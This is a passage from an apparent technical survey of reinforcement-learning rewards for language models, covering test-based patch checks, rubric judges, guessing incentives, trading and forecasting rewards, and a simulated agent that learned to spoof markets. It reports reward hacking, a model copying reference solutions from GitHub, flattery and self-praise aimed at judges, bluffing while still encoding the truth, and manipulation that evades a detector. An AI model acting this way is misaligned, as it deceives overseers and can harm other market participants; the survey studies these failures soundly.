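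The rule misses patches that leave the original bug partly unfixed, so the true share could be higher. It could also be a little lower, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches flagged as wrong, one confirmed 10 and the other 12. The 26.1% figure is close to Rajan's 28.5%, but it is a share of passing patches, while Rajan's is a share of tasks. The model in this audit had no access to the tests and had not learned to exploit them, but reinforcement learning would still have rewarded its wrong patches like any others that passed.

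The same tests often reject good work. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged had a test that would reject a reasonable fix, for example because the test called an internal function that the bug report never mentioned. For one task, adding a sentence with the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A developer who saw only the pass rates could easily mistake the faulty tasks for hard ones.

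Stricter tests catch more wrong patches, but they can also reject more correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, which lowered the top system's score from 78.80% to 62.20%. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team had first revised or removed new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they depended on particular behaviour of the developers' own patch. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed the official tests on 85.0% of tasks, but only 58.2% of its patches survived a search for inputs on which they behaved differently from the developers' fix. Some of those differences may be harmless, so the search may also have rejected correct patches.

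Even complete tests of behaviour would leave out things that developers care about. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes. It concluded that many changes that pass the tests would not be merged. Maintainers could reject a change for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the bug.

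Tests also don't show where a patch came from. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a leading model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them.

### Rubrics scored by a model

When a language model scores an output against a rubric, it marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria marked as met divided by the total weight. This reward can be too high because the model credits a criterion that the output does not meet, or because the output meets the criteria but is still a poor answer.

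In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable reference models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the fraction, by weight, of the trained model's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected.

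With the weak judge, the fraction of new credit that the reference models judged undeserved rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

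The judges made three kinds of error, in fairly equal numbers. For example, if a criterion requires an answer to name a drug and state its main risk, a judge might give credit for the drug alone, infer the risk from a vague remark about taking care, or accept any discussion of drug safety. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

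Other exploits influence the judge's general impression of the answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports self-praise in early experiments, where the model began adding assurances that it had followed every instruction.

A better judge does not fix a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. The three reference models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

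The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding faults. Listing the facts and warnings a medical answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A policy trained on such rubrics can keep adding material to earn more reward. The trained model's answers grew longer and contained more false claims, although Mahmoud and colleagues say these correlations do not prove the cause.

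The two problems are partly related. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one, while keeping the same rubrics, cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Each result comes from a single training run, and the reference models may share some of the judges' weaknesses.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards pay for guessing

Training can also teach a model the bad habit of guessing, even when the verifier makes no mistakes. If only correct answers are rewarded, a guess made with any confidence above zero, such as the 10% guess in the earlier example, has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

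GRPO passes this preference for guessing on to the policy. If six of eight rollouts are guesses, one of them correct, and the other two are "I don't know", the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven rollouts get −0.38 each. The six guesses average about +0.13, so the update favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and the chance of being right is $p$, a guess earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. This is more than zero only if

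$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the policy should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. When it is 10% confident, any penalty above 1/9 makes "I don't know" the better choice.

Too large a penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to abstain from almost every problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems. At first, 70% of the answers it gave were correct. By the formula, abstaining on every problem should earn more reward than answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. The model kept answering at a penalty of roughly 3, slightly above that threshold, but at roughly 9 it learned to abstain almost every time.

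Bottman and Oblomkov mainly study rewards for claims that no one can check. They showed a model a short Python program and asked whether it was correct. The model could say that the program was buggy and give an input on which it fails, which a checker can confirm. Or it could say that the program was correct, which no finite set of tests can prove. They gave a fixed reward $b$ for "correct" without checking it, so every buggy program represented one whose bug the tests had missed. The reward was $r$ for a valid failing input and zero for an invalid one.

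On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$, trying to find one earns $pr$ on average. Training should therefore favour the honest attempt when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

The results for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, with $b = 0.3$ and $p = 0.735$ before training, show what happened as $r$ increased:

| Reward $r$ for a valid failing input | $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
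|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

Just below the threshold, the model learned to call every program correct. At a ratio of 3, it called more than half of the correct programs buggy.

At 1.25, the model first stopped calling any program buggy, and then partly recovered. The explanation is that "correct" is the right verdict on half of the programs, and learning to give it there makes the model more likely to give it everywhere. Bottman and Oblomkov add this effect to the condition for a training step to increase honesty:

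$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\kappa$ is the pull from correct programs relative to the push from buggy ones, and $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong at first and fades once the model consistently recognises correct programs.

The success rate can also change during training. On a set of logic puzzles with the same structure, four runs started just below the threshold, at 0.95. Honesty fell in all of them, to as low as 6% in one, but ended between 68% and 85% because the model had become better at producing valid answers. In four control runs, honest attempts earned a random reward with the same initial average, so getting better at the puzzles did not increase the reward, and honesty ended at 1% or less in all four.

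The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and every code result comes from a single run. The formula also assumes a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and dividing by it moves the threshold.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether models that always bluff have lost the ability to tell the two kinds of logic puzzle apart. They fitted a simple classifier to the original model's internal activations on the puzzles, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly between 92% and 99% of the time, so the models still encoded the information but had stopped reporting it.

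## Market returns and resolved forecasts as rewards

The outcome of a share purchase or an election forecast determines its reward, so nobody has to write an answer key or a test suite. But chance also affects the outcome, so a careless decision can earn a higher reward than a careful one.

### Reinforcement learning from market feedback

*What Teaches Robots to Walk, Teaches Them to Trade too* (Saqur, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning from market feedback (RLMF). The title refers to four-legged robots that learn to adjust to unfamiliar ground. Saqur wanted a language model to adjust in a similar way when a market changes and the old links between news and prices stop holding. The model reads a day's news and recent price data, then answers "rise", "fall" or "neutral". To train it, Saqur kept much of the RLHF pipeline, including the reward model, and added a term for the squared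 gap between the model's answer and what the market did.

Later systems compute the reward for a decision directly from prices. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, compare each decision with one of five labels, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". The label depends on a weighted average of the share's price changes over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, each divided by the share's recent volatility. The highest 15% of these averages become "strong buy" and the next 32% "buy", so nearly half of the labels recommend buying. Xiao and colleagues justify this by the long-run rise of the large companies in their data.

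*Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a less direct role. The model reads a description of the market and selects up to ten of 40 numerical signals that analysts use to rank shares. A fixed formula ranks the shares by those signals, and the portfolio holds the top ten for five days. The reward is the portfolio's return minus the index's return, with a deduction if a second language model finds the explanation illogical or invented. The deduction can be as large as the excess return, so with the worst possible explanation, a 3% gain over the index gets a reward of zero and a 3% shortfall is scored as a 6% shortfall.

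The model that Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026), in *FinSMART*, trained reads a news article about a company and labels it positive, negative or neutral. The market supplies the correct label, $y$. It is $+1$ if the share rose on the day of publication and beat the S&P 500 index by more than 0.5 percentage points, $-1$ if the share fell and trailed the index by more than 0.5 points, and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts $d$, the reward is

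$$R(d,y) = \begin{cases} +2.0 & \text{right direction } (d = y \neq 0) \\ +0.1 & \text{both neutral } (d = y = 0) \\ -1.5 & \text{opposite direction } (d = -y \neq 0) \\ -1.0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Iacovides and colleagues deliberately made the reward asymmetric so that the model would not always answer "neutral". But the formula can also favour guessing a direction when the article gives no hint of one, much as a right-or-wrong reward favours a guess over "I don't know". For example, if a large rise and a large fall each have a 25% chance, "neutral" earns −0.45 on average and "positive" earns −0.375.

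This reward also differs from profit in its timing. It uses the return on the day an article is published, but a trader who reads the article can usually buy only afterwards. Iacovides and colleagues chose that day because the signal was much stronger. For one news source, the correlation between the original model's labels and the share's performance against the index was 0.41 on the same day and 0.03 on the next. Some of the same-day correlation may exist because journalists write about price moves that have already happened. A model can earn the reward by recognising a report of a fall, which doesn't help it predict the next one. The tests, however, used next-day returns, and the trained model ranked shares slightly better than the strongest earlier system (a rank correlation of 0.061 against 0.053).

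Any of these rewards would also pay for profitable manipulation or collusion.

### How little one return reveals

Suppose a model's trades beat the market by 0.2% on average, and the result of a single trade typically lands 8 percentage points above or below that average. Over $n$ independent trades, the standard error of the average is $8\%/\sqrt{n}$. For the edge to stand two standard errors above zero,

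$$0.2\% = 2 \times \frac{8\%}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 80^2 = 6{,}400$$

Each return is perfectly checkable, yet it takes thousands of them to show that the model has any skill.

GRPO compares far fewer. If one rollout picks a share with the 0.2% edge and another picks a share with none, the gap between their returns has a standard deviation of about 11.3 percentage points, so the better choice earns more only about 50.7% of the time. The updates still point in the right direction on average, so with an endless supply of new, independent trades, the noise would slow learning but not misdirect it.

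Real price histories are short, and the trades in them overlap. A year has about 240 trading days, but only 24 ten-day periods that don't overlap. Asking the policy for many decisions on each day adds prompts but no new market history. If one company happened to do well that year, the policy can earn reward by choosing it regardless of the news.

The results from *Alpha-R1* give an idea of how much luck remains in a year-long test. As baselines, Jiang and colleagues ran two older reinforcement-learning methods, A2C and PPO, under the same trading rules in 2025. On an index of small American companies, A2C gained 55.7% and PPO lost 25.8%. The ranking reversed on an index of small Chinese companies, where A2C lost 8.0% and PPO gained 15.3%.

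Jiang and colleagues' own system returned 47.9% on the S&P 500, compared with 19.3% for holding the index and 12.9% for the same model before training. They calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio, which estimates the probability that a strategy's return relative to its risk reflects more than luck, after allowing for the number of strategies tried. Under their most cautious count of those strategies, the ratio was between 0.39 and 0.85, below the usual standard of 0.95. They conclude that broader claims need several years of testing.

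### Training on returns alone in *Trade-R1*

Several of the same researchers examined what happens to a model's reasoning when profit is the only reward. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Chinese financial news from July 2024 to June 2025. Each prompt combined a day's news with one of 15 investing styles, such as seeking reliable dividends. The model chose shares and explained its choice. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten trading days, minus the index's return and trading costs. GRPO compared eight rollouts per prompt.

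To assess the explanations, a program first retrieved the news passages that mentioned the chosen shares. Another language model, Doubao-seed-1.8, then gave three scores between 0 and 1 for whether the passages supported the reasoning, whether the reasoning led to the choice, and whether the passages supported the choice. The consistency score, $s$, is their average. Sun and colleagues also reported a hallucination rate.

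They tested the models on news from July to October 2025, in China and in the United States. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Reward in training | Return, China | Consistency, China | Hallucination, China | Return, US | Consistency, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.6% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 0.23 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Fixed bonus for consistency | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.004 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
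| Return scaled by consistency | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.001 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone raised the return on Chinese shares by five percentage points, but the consistency score fell by half and the hallucination rate rose more than tenfold. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. They believe the model learned which shares had been doing well and then invented reasons for choosing them.

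Whether the term fits depends on the intended goal. Training helped the model profit in the Chinese market over the following four months, at least in this test, but made it worse at analyzing the news soundly and at applying its skill in another country.

The drop in consistency is fairly good evidence that the explanations stopped matching the choices, because this run's reward did not depend on the judge. The evidence that the model had memorised winning shares is more indirect. Helff and colleagues exposed memorised answers by renaming trains, but Sun and colleagues report no similar test with disguised company names.

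### The two repaired rewards

The first repair adds a fixed bonus for consistency to the market return $r$:

$$G = r + 2s$$

The second scales the return by the consistency score:

$$G = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A 4% gain then gives a reward of 6 with perfect consistency and 2 with none. A 4% loss gives −4 with perfect consistency and −8 with none. More consistent reasoning therefore raises the reward whether the trade makes or loses money.

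A simpler formula, $r \times s$, lacks this property. When the return is negative, a lower consistency score makes the loss smaller, so the formula rewards bad reasoning about losing trades. Sun and colleagues observed this effect in a version trained with the formula, which had a consistency score of 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones. With the second repair, the score on losing decisions was 0.97.

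Neither repair removes luck from the reward. Under the second repair, a rollout with a lucky 10% gain and a consistency score of zero gets a reward of 5, while one with a 3% gain and perfect reasoning gets 4.5. If both are in the same group, the update favours the lucky one.

Sun and colleagues argue that the second formula reduces noise because it halves the reward for a profitable trade with worthless reasoning, which cuts the variance to a quarter. But the formula also multiplies a gain by 1.5 when the reasoning is perfect, which raises the variance to 2.25 times its original value. By the end of training, almost every output had a reasoning score close to 1.

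At that point, the formula multiplies gains by about 1.5 and losses by about 1, which favours gambling. An even chance of gaining or losing 8% gives an average reward of 2, while a certain gain of 1% gives a reward of only 1.5. The results do not show whether the trained model learned to exploit this. The portfolio's largest fall in value during the Chinese test was 9.8% with the untrained model and 12.0% with the second repair, but it was also 12.0% with the fixed bonus, which does not favour gambling.

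The evidence that the second repair produces skill that transfers between markets is weak. All three trained versions earned less than the untrained model on American shares. Sun and colleagues emphasise that the second repair did better there than the other two, but it led training on returns alone by only 2.7 percentage points, and its five runs had a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

Those runs also shared the same four months of prices, so the standard deviation leaves out most of the luck. Four months contain only about eight separate ten-day periods, and both markets were rising, with the Chinese index gaining 17.9% and the American one 10.4%. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model beat Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which are all much stronger in general, by 6 to 10 points in China, but it trailed all three in the United States. Because the rankings differ so much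 between the two markets, the test gives limited information about which training method is best.

The repaired models' consistency scores also need caution, because they come from the kind of judgment that training rewarded, and the paper describes only one judge. The experiments with answer checkers and rubrics showed that a policy can learn to satisfy one judge without improving according to any other. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they stopped training at a fixed step and do not know whether a model trained for longer would learn to get around the judge.

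The result depended heavily on whether the judge read the whole news document, about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or selected passages totaling about 10,000 tokens. With the whole document, the same reward formula gave a Chinese return of only 26.5%, below the untrained model's 32.6%.

### Forecasts and proper scoring rules

Forecasts of yes-or-no events allow a better-behaved reward, because the model can state how confident it is. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The model read a question and news headlines from before a chosen date, then gave a probability $q$. Once the event had resolved, the reward was the negative Brier score:

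$$R = -(q - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The first term reaches its maximum, zero, when $q = p$, so the best policy is to state the true probability. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Unlike a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it does not encourage overconfident forecasts.

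Single outcomes are still noisy. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 0.8 beats a forecast of 0.9 one time in ten. But the noise is much easier to average out than in the trading example. The better forecast's lead averages 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.06, so about 144 independent questions would put the average lead two standard errors above zero. Telling 0.9 from 0.88 would take about 3,600 questions.

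### How GRPO's normalisation undoes the scoring rule

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the training algorithm preserves the sizes of the rewards, and standard GRPO does not. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and a group contains two rollouts, one forecasting 0.9 and the other 1.0.

| | Event happens (90%) | Event does not happen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
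| Reward for forecasting 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| Reward for forecasting 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.10 |
| Advantage of 1.0, without division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of 1.0, with division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The overconfident forecast of 1.0 scores slightly above its group's mean nine times out of ten and far below it the tenth time. Subtracting the mean preserves that difference in size, so the forecast's average advantage is slightly negative, as it should be. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small gains and the large loss the same size. Only their frequency then matters, so the forecast's average advantage becomes positive.

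With two rollouts, the average normalised advantage of the higher forecast is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This is positive whenever the event is more likely than not, no matter how extreme the forecast already is. Roughly the same holds in larger groups when the forecasts are close together. The update therefore pushes forecasts for likely events towards 100% and forecasts for unlikely events towards 0%.

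Turtel and colleagues saw this when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. The model's output described this as extremely unlikely, which may have been reasonable, but gave it a probability of zero. When they removed the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

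With this change, the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote broken sentences, neither of which the Brier score penalises. Turtel and colleagues added deductions for foreign-language text, gibberish and missing explanations. In a larger run with these deductions, the faults became less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

Their best model used ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones, and combined seven forecasts for each of 1,265 test questions. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25:

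| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both accuracy and calibration, but the market remained much more accurate. Turtel and colleagues estimate that the ReMax model would still have made a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433. In their simulation, it bought one share on every question, on whichever side the market priced below the model's forecast, and paid an extra cent per share for costs. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied.

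If the questions were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14 in either direction. The $52 profit is hard to explain by luck alone, but the $13 lead over o1 is less certain. Many Polymarket questions are about the same events, so the true uncertainty is larger. The simulation also assumes that someone would have sold the shares at those prices.

### A forecast score that can reward losing trades

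Forecasters can make money despite being less accurate than the market, or lose money on forecasts that score well. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that the M6 forecasting competition also showed a gap between predictive skill and profitable decisions. The gap is easy to see in a study of share prices, because its scoring formula is a poor measure of expected profit.

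Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained models to investigate companies in the S&P 500. The model could call tools to look up prices, indicators and news available on a given date. It then forecast the share's return over a period of between one and 126 trading days. If the forecast is $f$ and the actual return is $y$, the score is zero when they have different signs. When the signs match, it is

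$$\text{score} = \frac{2\min(|f|,|y|)}{|f|+|y|}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is multiplied by 100 in the results below. For an actual rise of 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 75, +0.5% scores 18, and −1% scores 0.

The researchers first trained the models to imitate 3,631 investigations by a teacher model that knew the answers, after removing examples that used future information or unreasonable arguments. They then used reinforcement learning, with the score as the main reward. Imitation raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 27.4 to 46.3, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.7. The best general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, scored 52.4, and a simple rule based on price momentum scored 42.0.

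To see how this score differs from profit, suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising 2% and a 40% chance of falling 5%. A forecast of +2% scores 60 on average, and no other forecast does better. The best negative forecast, −5%, scores only 40. Yet the average return is

$$0.6 \times 2\% - 0.4 \times 5\% = -0.8\%$$

Some shares usually rise a little but occasionally fall far enough to make their average return negative. The score rewards the model for matching a likely outcome and gives little weight to rare large losses, so the best-scoring forecast for these shares can be positive. A trader who bought whenever that forecast was positive would lose money on them.

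This also casts doubt on Guo and colleagues' criticism that untrained models' forecasts were too small. A forecaster who reports the average of the possible outcomes should usually give a small number, because gains and losses largely cancel. If the expected return is 0.2% and the noise is 8%, a forecast of 0.2% is the correct average but scores poorly almost every time. Training raised the typical size of the 30-billion-parameter model's forecasts from 18% of the actual move to 86%. Forecasts of that size fit the scoring rule, but they might lead a reader to expect much larger returns than the evidence supports.

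Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 24.0 to 47.0, and two checks show that part of this gain came from the size of its forecasts alone. Multiplying the untrained model's forecasts by a suitable constant for each time horizon raised its score to 34.2 without adding information about any company. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the trained model's forecasts among different shares, its score fell to 28.3, still above the untrained model's 24.0. The drop from 47.0 shows that the trained model had also learned something about individual shares.

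The headline scores come from selected tasks. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. Nobody can apply that filter in advance, because it uses the outcome. For March to June 2026, they also tested all 412 candidate tasks, of which 130 had passed the filter:

| Forecaster | 130 selected tasks | All 412 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30-billion-parameter model | 54.2 | 35.2 |
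| Momentum rule | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 46.5 | 25.9 |

The larger trained model stayed ahead, but the smaller one dropped below the momentum rule. These averages imply scores of about 16 for the smaller model and about 22 for the momentum rule on the 282 tasks that failed the filter. The training tasks had passed the same filter, so the models had trained on cases where the evidence pointed the right way. This may have made them rely too heavily on the evidence.

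Guo and colleagues found that training can improve this score on later dates and that, for the larger model, it can do so even without the filter. They did not measure trading costs or portfolio returns, so the results don't show that anyone could profit from the forecasts.

### Leakage from the future

A test on past events is misleading if the model already has information about how they turned out. Xu and colleagues distinguish two forms of this leakage. In feature leakage, the input contains information that wasn't available on the forecast date, such as a news page edited after that date. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome from its pretraining text.

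*Trading-R1* is exposed to the second form. Xiao and colleagues tested the model on June to August 2024 and trained it on data from January 2024 to May 2025, excluding the test months. The model could therefore learn from later news and prices which companies had done well in the meantime. Its Qwen3 base model also came out after the test period, in April 2025.

*FinSMART* trains on articles up to 2018 and tests on later ones. But its base model, Llama 3, dates from 2024, and its training data may include text about the market crash and recovery of 2020, which fell within the test period. An earlier system with the same base model returned 109.8% in the test, compared with 264.9% for *FinSMART*, so this leakage alone does not explain the improvement, though it could have inflated both figures. The return calculation also deducts no trading costs, although the strategy rebuilds its portfolio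 every day.

The share-price study gives an idea of how large the effect might be. Guo and colleagues began their test in May 2025, just after the release of the Qwen3 models they trained. The general-purpose models they used for comparison came out between June and August 2026, after most of the test dates. On the selected tasks, GLM-5.3, one of these comparison models, averaged about 64 over the first two test periods and 28 in the last. The momentum rule stayed near 42 throughout, so a change in the market is a less likely explanation for the decline. The researchers treat the decline as a weakness in forecasting, but it would also occur if GLM-5.3 had read about the earlier outcomes. In that case, the trained model's narrow overall lead understates its advantage.

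Turtel and colleagues took more precautions than most. Every test forecast had a date after the last training question had resolved. They removed questions when another model found headlines that revealed the answer. They also kept only questions whose original closing date had passed by the time they assembled the data. Without this last rule, a question's presence in the data could hint at its answer. If a question asks whether a minister will resign by December, and it has already resolved when the data ends in June, the minister has probably resigned, because a "no" would have had to wait until December.

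Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes caused severe overfitting. By a second pass, training has already updated the model using each question's outcome, so the model can earn reward by recalling that outcome.

### Changing markets and live training

Strict separation by date leaves the policy with outdated training data. It may learn that shares rise on news of lower interest rates, then encounter a year when investors read the same news as a sign of recession.

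Iacovides and colleagues addressed this by retraining *FinSMART* every six months on all the articles published so far. This raised its total return over the two and a half years of testing from 265% to 406%. They attribute the gain to adaptation, but each retrained model also had more data than the one before, and their analysis found that the gain tended to be larger when more articles had arrived. The experiment covered only a few retraining rounds in one stretch of history, which is too little to separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data.

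Training on events that have not happened yet is a more thorough answer to both leakage and ageing. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model this way every day. Its system turns material from 72 websites into about 2,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F on a particular date, and keeps 500 of them. At eight in the evening, the model searches the web and gives a probability for each question, and the system stores the complete rollouts. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the Brier rewards and updates the model.

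Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. The better calibration is surprising because they used GRPO, whose standard normalisation should have encouraged overconfidence, and they describe no change to it. The training was short, and the original models may have been so poorly calibrated that other improvements outweighed this effect, so a longer run would be a better test.

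Live training avoids leakage but has to wait for results. The system asks only about events due the next day, and about 36% of the outcomes were still unavailable when it checked. Han and colleagues discard those questions, which probably leaves the training data short of postponed events and events reported by slow official sources. The policy also gets no practice at the longer forecasts people often want help with.

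The models can also search prediction markets while they work, so a policy may earn a high reward by finding the relevant market and repeating its price, without analysing the event. That may be enough for someone who only wants an accurate number, but it is worthless to someone who wants to know more than the market does. The Brier score does not distinguish a copied price from an equally accurate forecast based on analysis. On the questions that Turtel and colleagues used, a model that repeated the Polymarket price would have scored 0.151, better than any model they trained.

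## Rule-breaking and harm to others under profit rewards

A reward based on market returns doesn't measure whether a trade was legal or what it cost customers and other traders. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a policy rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most through illegal manipulation, which could also make the market less stable. One form of manipulation the paper names is spoofing, in which a trader places orders it plans to cancel so that others misread supply or demand.

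Most of the trading models in the previous section could not have learned to manipulate the market, because they trained on recorded prices. Those prices stay the same whatever the policy buys, so a misleading order would have earned nothing. Researchers have therefore tested the prediction in simulated markets that react to orders.

### A trading agent that learned to spoof

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, trained a trading agent, rather than a language model, in a simulated stock market. The agent used Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. It could buy, sell, bid slightly below the current price, cancel or refresh its bids, or wait. Its reward was its profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange.

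A thousand of the other simulated traders ignored the order book, the list of bids and offers that nobody has yet accepted. Ten high-frequency traders used it to predict prices, so they were easy to mislead. If an agent that already owns shares adds large bids, these traders take the bids as a sign of demand and push the price up. The agent can then sell its shares and cancel the bids.

Byrd first programmed a trader to do this, and trained a neural network to recognise its pattern of orders. This detector gives a score between 0 and 1. The Q-learning agent then maximised profit with no hint about spoofing. The profits below are averages per trader for one simulated day:

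| Agent | Agent's profit | Detector score | High-frequency traders' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to trade honestly | $517 | 0.00 | −$1,654 |
| Q-learning, can only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.00 | −$1,776 |
| Q-learning, all actions | $61,764 | 0.76 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, detector reduces rewards | $19,987 | 0.07 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, detector influences choices | $21,871 | 0.04 | −$83,964 |

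The agent with all actions available earned about 150 times as much as the restricted version, and the detector flagged much of its trading. This supports the prediction for a simple learner in a market where spoofing is profitable.

The agent's profit was also a poor guide to its effect on others. Based on the figures, the ten high-frequency traders together appear to have lost about $7 million a day, of which the agent received only $62,000. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the order book. Byrd presumes that the high-frequency traders had been exploiting these thousand traders and no longer could.

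The last two rows show two attempts to discourage spoofing. One multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by 1 minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 gain with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. The other applied the same factor to the estimated value of each action when the agent chose what to do next. (This makes a suspicious action look better if its estimated value is negative, like the simple formula that Sun and colleagues rejected.) Both methods brought the average score below 0.1 and cut the agent's profit by about two-thirds.

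The lower score is weak evidence that the manipulation stopped, because both methods pushed the agent to keep that score low. Ngo and colleagues warn that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors catch can teach a policy to misbehave more subtly. The high-frequency traders' losses fell by almost 90%, but they were still about 50 times as large as with an honest agent. The agent may have been using its extra actions lawfully, or it may have manipulated the market in ways the detector had not learned to recognise.

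The law may not cover such an agent either. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone accepts it, and Byrd notes that the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. If an agent learns to spoof although nobody intended it to, there may be no violation, and deducting fines from the reward would then not discourage it.

### How to tell a cartel from a high price

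Profit-seeking can also harm customers if competing sellers keep prices high. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied this with small language models. In their main game, two firms sell competing products, and each sets a new price every period after seeing recent prices. They trained the models with GRPO and rewarded each price with that period's profit plus discounted profits from later periods.

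If each product costs 1 to supply, the competitive price is about 1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more by changing its own price alone. A monopolist would charge about 1.92.

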